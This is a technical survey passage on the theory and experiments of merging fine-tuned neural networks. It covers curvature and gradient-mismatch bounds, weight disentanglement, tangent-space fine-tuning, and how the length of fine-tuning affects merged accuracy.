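Size can still predict harm reasonably well if updates have no special tendency to follow the sharp or the flat directions of another task's loss. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) uses this argument to replace the full Hessian by its average curvature. For $n$ weights, with $\text{tr}(H_A)$ the sum of the curvatures, the expected added loss is

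$$\tfrac12\,\frac{\text{tr}(H_A)}{n}\,\lVert\tau_B\rVert^2 .$$

In the example above, the average curvature is 5.05, so an update of length 2 in a random direction raises the loss by 10.1 on average. The increase ranges from 0.2 along the flat direction to 20 along the sharp one. *USA* (2026) instead bounds the increase using the largest curvature, which gives the worst-case value of 20 here. In real networks, the worst case is much further from the average because a few directions are very sharp and most are nearly flat.

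Moayedikia tested the curvature formula on a small transformer with three random seeds. The formula's values correlated with the damage from merging, but no more strongly than the size of the displacement did. The formula could still be correct, because Moayedikia had to estimate the curvature from squared gradients, which can be a poor substitute for the Hessian. But the result means that measuring curvature may not be worth the effort in practice.

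The formula also leaves out two things. Fine-tuning rarely ends at an exact minimum, and the curvature changes along the way to the merged weights. Moayedikia's full bound includes both:

$$L_A(\theta_A+d)-L_A(\theta_A)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_A\,d+\epsilon\lVert d\rVert+\frac{\rho}{6}\lVert d\rVert^3 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the leftover slope and $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature changes. The leftover slope dominates for very short steps and the cubic term for long ones. The curvature term, which most merging theory is about, dominates only in between.

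### Gradient mismatch

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, compare the merged network with an ideal target, the network that joint training on all the tasks would produce. They assume that fine-tuning minimises the task's loss plus a penalty for leaving the base model. In the simplest case the penalty is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty balances the gradient of the task's loss $\ell_t$, so

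$$\tau_t=-\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t).$$

Crisostomi also links task vectors to gradients, by a different argument. The target $\theta^*$ satisfies a similar equation, $\theta^*-\theta_0=-\sum_t\alpha_t\nabla\ell_t(\theta^*)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight given to task $t$. Subtracting the merged network's displacement from both sides gives

$$\theta^*-\Big(\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=-\sum_t\alpha_t\big[\nabla\ell_t(\theta^*)-\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)\big].$$

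The term in square brackets is the gradient mismatch, which measures how much the slope of a task's loss differs between the target and that task's expert. Task arithmetic gets close to the target if the slopes barely change between the two, but not if the loss curves sharply between them.

This equation is exact under the assumptions, but it contains $\theta^*$, which people merge in order to avoid training. Daheim and colleagues therefore approximate the change in slope with each expert's Hessian. The result is a weighted merge in which each expert counts for more on the weights to which its own task is sensitive. Without the penalty and with equal task weights, the merged update is

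$$\tau_{\text{merged}}=\Big(\sum_t H_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t H_t\,\tau_t .$$

For example, let $H_A=\text{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $H_B=\text{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, with $\tau_A=(1,\,0)$ and $\tau_B=(-1,\,1)$. Fine-tuning moved the first weight in opposite directions for the two tasks, and simple addition gives (0, 1), which raises the loss on task A by 5.05. But task B hardly depends on that weight. The weighted merge gives about (0.98, 0.99), which raises the loss by 0.05 on task A and 0.20 on task B. So two updates can change a weight in opposite directions without any real conflict between the tasks.

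Daheim and colleagues tested their method on RoBERTa by adding four sentiment tasks to a model already trained on film reviews. With every coefficient set to 1, task arithmetic averaged 91.8% over the five datasets and the new method 94.5%, while training on all the data gave 95.0%. Networks with less gradient mismatch also made fewer errors. But task arithmetic reached 94.4% when its coefficient was tuned on the test data, and plain averaging reached 94.1%, so the new method's use of curvature mostly replaced tuning the coefficient. On eight image tasks, the method was also clearly better when the coefficient was badly chosen, but only slightly better at the best coefficient. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) returned to the RoBERTa test and also found that the method beat plain averaging only slightly. Five datasets of review sentiment are an easy case, though, because one set of weights can serve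 them all.

The full Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so these methods usually keep one number per weight, estimated from squared gradients. In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards interactions between weights. They compute the curvature only within the few directions that account for most of the experts' updates, which keeps the matrices small. On eight image tasks and three sizes of CLIP, they report higher average accuracy than TSV when both methods keep the same number of directions. Their derivation assumes that every expert lies in a low-loss region for every other task. This is a stronger condition than a shared basin for one task, and experts on unrelated tasks may not meet it.

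### Weight disentanglement

The arguments so far ask how much loss a merge adds. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ask what the network's outputs must do for task arithmetic to work perfectly. Suppose that the tasks have no inputs in common. Then on an input from task $t$, the merged network should behave as if only task $t$'s vector were present, and on any other input it should behave like the base model:

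$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to task }t,\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

They call a network with this property weight disentangled with respect to those task vectors. To measure departures from it for two tasks, they count how often adding the other task's vector changes the predicted class:

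$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\sim t}\big[\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)\ne\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. For pairs of image tasks on CLIP ViT-B/32, this error was small near the base model and grew once the coefficients rose above 1.

The definition of disentanglement comes close to restating what successful merging is, without explaining why some updates achieve it. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so two task vectors that do nothing would satisfy it perfectly. It is still useful because it separates interference from the quality of the experts and can show that an explanation of interference is wrong.

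Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested where the property comes from by fine-tuning image transformers from random weights instead of pretrained ones, with the same random start for every task. On ViT-B/32, the fine-tuned networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged network scored only 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. Pretraining must therefore organise the weights in some way that lets different updates affect different inputs.

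### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

A natural explanation for disentanglement is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves as a linear function of them. Its outputs would then follow the tangent at the base model,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\tau .$$

In such a network, the effects of several task vectors add up. B's vector may still interfere with task A by changing the outputs on A's inputs, but that change does not depend on which other vectors are present.

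Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this explanation by putting ordinary task vectors into the linear formula. The single-task accuracies fell well below those of the real experts, so ordinary fine-tuning had used more than the linear part. They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which makes the formula exact, and called this fine-tuning in the tangent space. The table shows the results of merging ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on eight image tasks.

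| | Average accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | – |
| Ordinary experts | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linear formula | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Experts fine-tuned in the tangent space | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The third row has a higher normalised accuracy than the second, even though the merged network is much worse, because the linear formula weakened the experts and the merge kept a larger share of their reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning in the tangent space recovered most of the experts' accuracy while keeping interference low. The gain over merging ordinary experts was smaller on the larger ViT-L/14, where average accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.5%. Tangent-space fine-tuning also helps a network forget an unwanted task. After the task vector was subtracted, ViT-B/32 scored 10.9% on that task with tangent-space fine-tuning and 24.0% without it, with similar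 accuracy on ImageNet.

In the linear case, we can say more precisely when training on one task leaves a model's outputs on another nearly unchanged. Training on task B changes the output on a new input $x$ by a weighted sum over B's training examples, where each term is the overlap between the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at that example. If images from task A use different gradient directions from images of task B, the sum is close to zero for task A's images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the functions used by a model trained on satellite photographs were much more active on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars. They note that this separation is sufficient for disentanglement but not always necessary, since effects can also cancel.

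Fine-tuning in the tangent space takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, though only by a constant factor. It also has to be chosen before training, so it can't help with already published experts. And it can make the experts less accurate. On six image tasks, Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured 87.5% accuracy for linear experts and 93.8% for ordinary ones. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a curvature-based penalty to linear fine-tuning to discourage updates from changing what the network does on other tasks.

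### Cross-task linearity

Although ordinary experts don't follow the tangent at the base model, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a weaker regularity between pairs of them. If $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for some input, then for experts on two different tasks,

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j\big)\approx\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j).$$

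Cross-task linearity means that averaging the weights of fine-tuned models approximately averages their hidden states. In experiments, the merged model's hidden states had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the original models' hidden states. The experiments covered small networks on digits and photographs, published image transformers, and T5 language models, but not large modern language models.

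Averaged hidden states are useful only if the later layers can extract both experts' information from them. To test this, Zhou, Chen and colleagues averaged two ViT-B/32 experts' hidden states after the ninth block and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. The averaged states performed comparably on both tasks, while a single expert's hidden states worked for only one task.

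Cross-task linearity implies that the effects of several task vectors roughly add up. Zhou, Chen and colleagues present this as a link to weight disentanglement, but weight disentanglement also requires task B's vector to have no effect on task A's inputs, which their theorem does not guarantee. A merged network's hidden states could be the exact average of the fine-tuned networks' hidden states, and the network could still lose much of each skill, as when a merge crosses no loss barrier but keeps only half of an expert's advantage.

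Pretraining mattered here too. In small ResNets, linearity became more accurate with more pretraining, and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The amount of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. Their theorem bounds the error, for a network with a single output, by

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2$$

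plus smaller terms, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the output. Halfway between the experts, the factor is $\tfrac18$, as in the formula for averaging.

Averages of model weights can behave almost linearly even when the tangent at the base model fails, partly because a straight line between two points on a gently curved graph stays close to the graph, while a tangent drawn at one point drifts away from it. For a parabola, the error halfway along the connecting line is a quarter of the tangent's error by the time it reaches the other point.

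### Where to take the linear forecast

The first formula in this account used the Jacobian at expert A, the network that receives B's update. Many theories use the Jacobian at the base model instead, because every expert starts there. In November 2026 Hidekel and Raviv tested which point gives the better forecast. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on six image tasks, giving 30 ordered pairs of experts, and repeated the training to get six independent sets. For each pair they added B's task vector to expert A at a strength of 0.2 and compared the actual change in outputs with the forecast $0.2\,J_A(\theta)\,\tau_B$. They measured the match by the cosine between the two, which is 1 when the forecast points in the same direction as the actual change and 0 when it is unrelated.

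The forecast had an average cosine of 0.949 when the Jacobian was taken at expert A, and a cosine of 0.122 when it was taken at the base model. The Jacobian was then taken at other points to test whether distance caused the difference.

| Where the Jacobian was taken | Distance from expert A, in lengths of A's task vector | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 0.949 |
| A random step away from expert A | 1 | 0.945 |
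| A longer random step away | 1.41 | 0.942 |
| An expert on a third task | 1.41 | 0.349 |
| The base model | 1 | 0.122 |
| A random step away from the base model | 1.41 | 0.116 |

Random steps hardly affected the forecast, even when they were longer than the distance back to the base model. The forecast failed when the step undid A's own fine-tuning, which had changed how A's outputs respond to other weight changes. The response to B's vector had turned by 45 degrees after about 16 of the 2,000 training steps and stopped turning by about step 50, when the weights had covered only a fifth of their final distance. The strength of the response hardly changed. Responses to random vectors turned on the same schedule, so the early change has little to do with task B in particular.

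At a strength of 0.2, the forecast at expert A predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.13 percentage points. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.26 points, so there was little harm to forecast. The forecast was more useful for individual images. It found 82% of those whose predicted class changed, and 79% of the images it flagged did change. At a strength of 0.4, the forecast drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual drop, while the cosine between the task vectors had a correlation of only 0.12, which is consistent with the angle between updates being a poor guide.

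A completely merged network is too far from each expert for a single forecast to be accurate. For task arithmetic with six tasks, the forecast at each expert had a cosine of 0.72 and missed the accuracy by 11.3 points on average. Hidekel and Raviv then took the Jacobian one quarter and three quarters of the way to the merged network and averaged the two forecasts. The cosine rose to 0.98 and the error fell to 3.1 points. So the harm from a real merge builds up over many small, nearly linear steps, but the right linear approximation changes along the way.

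These results weaken theories that predict interference from derivatives at the base model. *DisTaC* (2025), for example, expands each task's loss around the base model to study what happens when two task vectors are combined. Moayedikia's proposed training method has a similar problem, because it limits movement along directions to which the base model is sensitive. Its guarantee also assumes that every expert's curvature stays within a fixed multiple of the base model's. Moayedikia notes that this multiple can become very large if a task's loss becomes sensitive to a direction that was flat at the base model. An early change in the experts' responses makes such new sensitivity more likely, though Hidekel and Raviv did not measure loss curvature.

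Weight disentanglement does not depend on where derivatives are taken, because its definition compares the outputs of real networks and uses no derivatives. The choice of point also makes no difference for experts trained in the tangent space, because their Jacobian is the same everywhere. Daheim and colleagues approximate gradients around each expert, which is the better choice of point, but the target may still be too far away for one approximation to hold.

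The case against the base model is also weaker for language models. With adapters for Pythia-1.4B, the cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 at the receiving expert and 0.53 to 0.54 at the base. Hidekel and Raviv describe these tests as pilots, and this one covered only two ordered pairs. The reason may be that LoRA adapters or larger models change the responses less, but we can't tell which from these tests. Even a good forecast of the outputs may not predict the quality of generated text. On the smaller Pythia-410M, forecasts correlated at 0.77 with changes in loss when the model predicted each next word-piece of a given text, but at only 0.02 with the decline in quality when it generated its own text.

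## How far and how long a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning a model for longer usually makes it better at its own task but also moves its weights further from the base model. That should make merging harder, because the approximations that explain why task vectors can be added together are accurate only for small weight changes. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that perform better on their own tasks still produce better merges.

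### Experts trained for 2 to 2,048 steps

Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight image tasks and the language model T5-Base on seven language tasks. The training runs lasted 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048 steps, and each merge combined models trained for the same number of steps. Studies with these image tasks typically use 2,000 steps.

The researchers chose a new coefficient on held-out data for every merge that needed one, so the results don't come from a coefficient that suited only one training length. They report raw accuracy because normalised accuracy would make merges of weak experts look too good. Experts that have barely changed from the base model might score 60% and merge into a network that also scores 60%, which gives a normalised accuracy of 1.

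Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the image experts improved from 88.4% to 90.0% on average, and the language experts from 78.2% to 81.9%. Most merges got worse over the same period. The table gives the average accuracy of the merged networks. In the last column, training on each task ended soon after its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving.

| Experts | Merging method | Best common training length | 2,048 steps | Early stopping |
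|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, full fine-tuning | Averaging | 65.9% (2,048 steps) | 65.9% | 64.5% |
| | Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256 steps) | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| | TIES | 75.8% (256 steps) | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| | DARE | 72.6% (256 steps) | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Image, LoRA | Averaging | 65.4% (128 steps) | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| | Task arithmetic | 67.0% (128 steps) | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| | TIES | 66.9% (128 steps) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
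| | DARE | 64.7% (64 steps) | 58.8% | 65.3% |
| Language, full fine-tuning | Averaging | 65.2% (1,024 steps) | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| | Task arithmetic | 73.7% (256 steps) | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| | TIES | 75.7% (256 steps) | 72.2% | 76.9% |

Longer training reduced merged accuracy most for LoRA adapters. On the image tasks, the accuracy of adapters merged with TIES fell by over 16 points, to near the 48.4% that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured for the base model, although the extra training had improved the individual adapters by about a point. Higher-rank adapters merged better at every training length, and their merged accuracy fell less with longer training.

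On the language tasks, task arithmetic with 256-step experts beat TIES with 2,048-step experts, so shorter training helped more than the better merging method. Longer training hurt TSV less. Its score with fully fine-tuned image experts peaked at 83.7% after 512 training steps and then fell by only about 0.6 points, though it fell by 2.4 points on the language tasks.

The decline also appeared in larger models. With the image model ViT-L/14, task arithmetic fell from 85.6% at 512 steps to 84.0% at 2,048. Versions of T5 with 770 million and 3 billion weights followed the same pattern as the 220-million version. Among fully fine-tuned models, the decline was worst in the older language model BERT, where TIES peaked at 69.0% after 32 steps and fell to 58.5%.

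Plain averaging of fully fine-tuned experts was the exception, with little or no decline. This is probably because averaging eight experts shrinks each update to an eighth of its size, which is usually too small, and longer training partly compensates by making the updates larger. Averaging still gave the lowest accuracy of the methods tested on these experts.

Horoi and colleagues deliberately varied training length, so these experiments show that training length itself affects merging. For the image models, the learning-rate schedule stretched with the length of the run, so the schedule and the training length changed together. But they trained T5 at a constant learning rate, and its merged models also performed worse after longer training.

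A newer study of large language models, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), reports partly different results. It measures training length relative to $T^*$, the point that separates undertrained from overfitted experts. Simple averaging worked best with experts trained for a quarter to three-quarters of $T^*$. By five times $T^*$, its mean score had fallen by 14 to 23 points, and its scores in individual areas such as mathematics had fallen by up to 45. TIES, and DARE combined with TIES, improved slightly with longer training. In Horoi and colleagues' experiments, longer training hurt TIES and DARE but mostly did not hurt averaging.

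The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different stretches of training. Most of Horoi and colleagues' experts had not passed their point of best accuracy by 2,048 steps, whereas an expert at five times $T^*$ is far past it. The models also differ in size and kind. Both studies found that some merging methods work best with experts that haven't finished learning, but which methods do seems to depend on the setting.

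### Memorised examples

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation late in training. By then, an expert is mostly memorising a few unusual examples, which changes its weights in ways that conflict between tasks. Merging then destroys much of what the expert memorised.

To find the unusual examples, they trained ten separate networks for 32 steps and measured how far the predicted probabilities for each training image were from the correct answer. Images with large errors are hard, often because they are atypical or mislabeled. After the first 100 steps of training, the hardest tenth accounted for more than half of the total loss. Between steps 256 and 2,048, the experts' accuracy on this tenth rose from 75.1% to 95.6%. Accuracy on the easiest tenth was 100% at both points.

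A network can learn a hard image by memorising it or by learning something more general. To tell these apart, Horoi and colleagues trained 40 networks on each dataset and left a random selection of images out of each network's training. The memorisation score of an image $x$ at step $t$ is

$$\text{mem}(x,t)=\mathbb{E}\big[c_t(x)\mid x\text{ in the training set}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[c_t(x)\mid x\text{ left out}\big],$$

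where $c_t(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If networks that trained on a certain photograph give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on average, and the others give it 0.4, the score is 0.5. For hard images the score rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. It stayed at about 0.05 for images of medium difficulty and never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

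Because the images each network trained on were chosen at random, this is causal evidence that networks memorise hard examples late in training. But the evidence that memorisation harms merging is only correlational, and parts of it are weak.

Two measures of conflict between experts rose only slightly between steps 256 and 2,048, when merges got worse. The share of weights that two experts had changed in opposite directions went from 7.8% to 8.0%, and the overlap between their most-changed weights went from 28.8% to 29.5%. A third measure, the variance of the changes across tasks, rose more than sixfold, but it is calculated around zero, so it would rise even if all eight updates were identical and grew larger. All three measures had also risen between steps 4 and 256, when merges were improving.

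Horoi and colleagues also looked at forgotten examples, the training images that an expert classified correctly and the merged network did not. More than half came from the hardest 30% of images. That fits the explanation, but hard images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so almost any change to the weights would affect them first, whether or not the expert had memorised them. Forgetting memorised images can't account for the whole decline either. If merging erased only what the experts had learned after step 256, the merged network would perform as it did at step 256, but it performed worse.

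Horoi and colleagues left out the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training images and merged the resulting experts. The merges consistently got worse, the opposite of what we would expect if memorising these images were simply harmful. Horoi and colleagues conclude that good merging needs some memorisation, as good performance on new data does. Hard images can contain rare but useful information, such as an unusual view of a traffic sign, and leaving them out from the start removes that information as well. A sharper test would be to train on all the images for 256 steps and then continue without the hardest ones.

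Long training may also make adapters harder to retrain. Instead of merging eight LoRA adapters, Horoi and colleagues kept them separate inside one larger network, added a router that chooses two adapters for each part of the input, and trained the router and adapters on all eight tasks for another 4,000 steps. The network reached 87.3% when it started from adapters trained for 256 steps, but 85.1% when it started from adapters trained for 2,048. Even adapters trained for four steps gave a better result than the 2,048-step ones. This suggests that conflict between added updates isn't the only problem, because the researchers never added the updates together and the adapters had time to adjust to each other.

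### Early stopping

The best training length differs between tasks, so Horoi and colleagues used accuracy on held-out data to choose when to stop. For T5, they checked it every 100 steps, stopped after five checks in a row without improvement, and kept the best version. Training took 485 steps on average, with large differences between tasks. The resulting experts were as accurate as those trained for 1,024 or 2,048 steps, but their merges were nearly five points better than merges of 2,048-step experts, with both task arithmetic and TIES. They also beat the best merges of experts that were all trained for the same number of steps.

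For the image models, early stopping meant checking every five steps, halving the learning rate after three checks without improvement, and ending training when the rate became negligible. Merged LoRA adapters then performed slightly better than at the best training length shared by all of them. For fully fine-tuned models, early stopping recovered most of the lost performance, but TIES remained about a point below its best result. The results of averaging fully fine-tuned experts got worse in both domains.

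Early stopping has to happen during training, so it can't help once an expert has been published. Horoi and colleagues recommend that developers publish an intermediate version, saved when held-out accuracy starts to level off, along with the final one.

### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, offer a mathematical reason why short training should help. Suppose that each expert takes one step of gradient descent from the base, using its entire training set to compute the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$ and $g_t=\nabla L_t(\theta_0)$, the task vector is

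$$\tau_t=-\eta\,g_t .$$

Task arithmetic with coefficient $\lambda$ then gives

$$\theta_0+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t=\theta_0-\lambda\eta\sum_t g_t .$$

If each model is fine-tuned for only one step, merging them gives the same weights as one step of joint training on the summed loss of all the tasks, at a learning rate of $\lambda\eta$.

They separate at the second step, because each expert now computes its gradient at its own new position. To first order, that gradient is $g_t-\eta H_t g_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the task's loss at the base. The task vector after two steps is therefore

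$$\tau_t\approx-2\eta\,g_t+\eta^2H_t\,g_t .$$

Joint training computes every gradient at one shared position, which has moved by $-\lambda\eta G$, where $G=\sum_s g_s$. Subtracting the result of joint training from the merged weights leaves

$$\lambda\eta^2\sum_t H_t\,(g_t-\lambda G).$$

The theorem as printed gives this term the opposite sign and omits the factor $\lambda$ in front, but this doesn't change the conclusion that the gap is zero if the losses don't curve and grows with curvature and with disagreement between the tasks' gradients. For $k$ steps, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues bound the $\eta^2$ term by a quantity proportional to $k(k-1)/2$, so it can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps.

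An example with a single weight shows this effect over a whole training run. Let the base be at 0, with $L_A=2(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Task A's loss is lowest at 1 and task B's at −1, and an error of the same size adds four times as much loss on task A. Take $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Steps | Expert A | Expert B | Merged | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
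| 2 | 0.64 | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.88 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Very many | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The best compromise is 0.6. The merged weight comes closest to this value after four steps, then drifts back to the base while both experts keep improving. Early in training, expert A has moved further because its loss is steeper, so task A has more influence on the merge. Once both experts have converged, their updates are the same size and cancel, so the merge no longer reflects which task is more sensitive. The Hessian-weighted merge of Daheim and colleagues restores this information. The example involves no memorisation, so the decline that Horoi and colleagues measured could have a second cause.

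### From one full-batch step to ordinary training

In the theorem, an epoch (one pass through the training data) is a single step. In ordinary training, each step uses a small batch of examples, so an epoch of 60,000 images in batches of 128 takes 469 steps.

The result carries over approximately to plain gradient descent with small batches. Over one epoch of $K$ equal batches, the batch gradients at the base average to the full gradient $g_t$, so the task vector is about $-\eta K g_t$ as long as the weights hardly move. Since $K$ is larger for larger datasets, a merge after one epoch resembles joint training in which the larger datasets count for more.

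It carries over less well to Adam, the optimiser used in most fine-tuning, including Horoi and colleagues' experiments. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same distance. In the example above, the weight would move by +0.1 in expert A and by −0.1 in expert B. The merged weight would stay at 0, whereas joint training would move it upwards, so the exact equivalence fails at the first step.

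Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues looked for signs of the same behaviour in practice. On seven image benchmarks, merging experts trained for one epoch gave about the same accuracy as merging fully trained ones. Crisostomi reports that the task vector after one epoch had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the task vector after two epochs, and above 0.6 with the one after ten. Much of an expert's direction therefore comes from its first epoch, although the later task vector includes the earlier one, which guarantees some similarity.

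These measurements also compare one stage of fine-tuning with another, whereas the theorem compares the one-epoch task vector with the gradient at the base. Hidekel and Raviv found that fine-tuning changed how the outputs responded to further weight changes within about 50 steps, so a gradient computed at the base may be out of date long before an epoch ends. Crisostomi describes extending the theorem to small batches and Adam as an open problem.

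The theorem also doesn't identify the best time to stop fine-tuning. It guarantees that merging matches joint training after one step, but a network has learned almost nothing by then. In Horoi and colleagues' experiments, the best merges came after dozens or hundreds of steps, when the experts had learned much more and the error from curvature was presumably still tolerable.

If curvature is the problem, frequent merging should help, because each merge gives the experts a new common starting point. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that alternated short periods of fine-tuning with merging. For the same total training, more frequent merges gave better results. However, this approach is close to ordinary joint training, and it doesn't help someone who only has experts that are already fine-tuned.

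### A stability bound for over-trained experts

*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines over-training in terms of performance on new data. It splits a merged network's error into two parts. The optimisation error is the part due to the network not fitting the training data as well as it could, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its loss on the training data and on new data. Longer training should reduce the optimisation error but may increase the generalisation gap.

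They bound the generalisation gap partly through stability, which measures how far the merged weights would move if one training example were different. If $\theta'$ is the merged network after such a replacement, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta'\rVert^2\le16\,\eta^2\sum_i\frac{\lambda_iK_i}{n_i}\big(\sigma_i^2+3\,b_i\,\zeta_i^2\big).$$

For task $i$, $K_i$ is the number of training steps, $n_i$ the number of training examples, $b_i$ the batch size and $\lambda_i$ the merging coefficient. $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise of single-example gradients, and $\zeta_i^2$ limits how much the task's gradient differs from the average gradient across tasks. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the number of steps doubles the bound. Li and colleagues conclude that merged accuracy should rise and then fall as training continues, or fall from the start if instability grows quickly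 enough.

The theory rests on five assumptions:

- The gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change.
- The noise from small batches has limited variance.
- Each task's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average gradient, whatever the weights are.
- The merging coefficients are not negative and add up to 1.
- The merged network's optimisation error is at most a constant times the squared gradient of the average loss.

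The fourth assumption rules out much of task arithmetic. With eight tasks and a typical coefficient of 0.3, the coefficients add up to 2.4. Plain averaging satisfies the assumption, but it is the method whose performance hardly declined with Horoi and colleagues' fully fine-tuned experts. Under the fifth assumption, the merged network can't get stuck at a flat point that is a poor compromise between the tasks.

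A more serious problem is that the predicted growth with $K$ needs a fixed learning rate, which neither proof allows. The proof of the stability bound requires a learning rate proportional to $1/K$, so $\eta^2K$ and the bound both shrink as training gets longer. The proof for the optimisation error sets the rate to $\sqrt{N/K}$ for $N$ tasks, which makes $\eta^2K$ constant.

At the rate $\sqrt{N/K}$, longer training still increases one term in the bound on the optimisation error. This term accounts for differences between the tasks' gradients and grows in proportion to $K$. The theory therefore gives better support to the idea that experts drift apart during long training than to the idea that they become too sensitive to single examples. This agrees with the gradient argument, where the gap also came from disagreement between tasks.

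Li and colleagues extend the theory to TIES and DARE by arguing that both methods reduce the differences between tasks, $\zeta_i^2$. But $\zeta_i^2$ depends on the tasks' loss functions, so deleting parts of an update after training can't change it. DARE's random deletions also make the updates more variable.

One study merged groups of networks fine-tuned on tasks drawn from a set of 20 image tasks, after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps. Loss rose steadily with training for some networks and fell steadily for others. The theory allows both outcomes, as well as a fall followed by a rise, so these results are a weak test of it. Merges also improved when the experts trained on all of their data instead of half. The bound predicts this, but more data usually produces better experts anyway.

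### Whether closeness to the base is enough

If long training harms merging by taking experts too far from the base, experts very close to it should merge safely. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose that a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both 0 in the base model, and that its scores on two tasks are

$$s_A=x-2y,\qquad s_B=y-2x .$$

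The expert $(\varepsilon,0)$ improves task A by $\varepsilon$ and harms task B by $2\varepsilon$, while the expert $(0,\varepsilon)$ improves task B by $\varepsilon$ and harms task A by $2\varepsilon$. Their updates are at right angles. Adding both updates to the base model lowers both of its scores by $\varepsilon$, and averaging them lowers both by $\varepsilon/2$. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is, because moving the experts closer to the base shrinks the help and the harm in proportion.

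When fine-tuned models stay close to their base model, their updates interact less. Applying two updates $u$ and $v$ together changes a task's loss by the change from $u$ alone, plus the change from $v$ alone, plus an interaction term. If both updates shrink by a factor of ten, their separate effects shrink by a factor of about ten, but the interaction shrinks by a factor of about a hundred. The effects of very small updates therefore add almost exactly, though the combined effect may still be harmful.

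Ji and colleagues then tested nearby experts in six language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. To create the experts without fine-tuning, they made 5,000 copies of each model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies on seven tasks such as mathematics, programming and putting the sentences of a story in order, and picked the best copy for each task. They repeated this with five separate sets of copies and merged the two experts for each of the 21 pairs of tasks. A merge counted as a success only if the merged model beat the base model on both tasks.

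For the five models with at least 1.5 billion weights, averaging the two best copies succeeded in 26.9% of cases. In 57.9%, the merged model did worse than the base on at least one task. A more careful procedure raised the success rate to 53.1%. It scored every candidate on both tasks, favored pairs whose updates shared few directions, tested up to 50 merges on separate data and kept the base model if none of them helped. Without the preference for few shared directions, the same procedure still reached 49.1%, so most of the improvement came from scoring the candidates and testing many merges. Choosing one copy that did well on both tasks, without merging, reached 49.7%.

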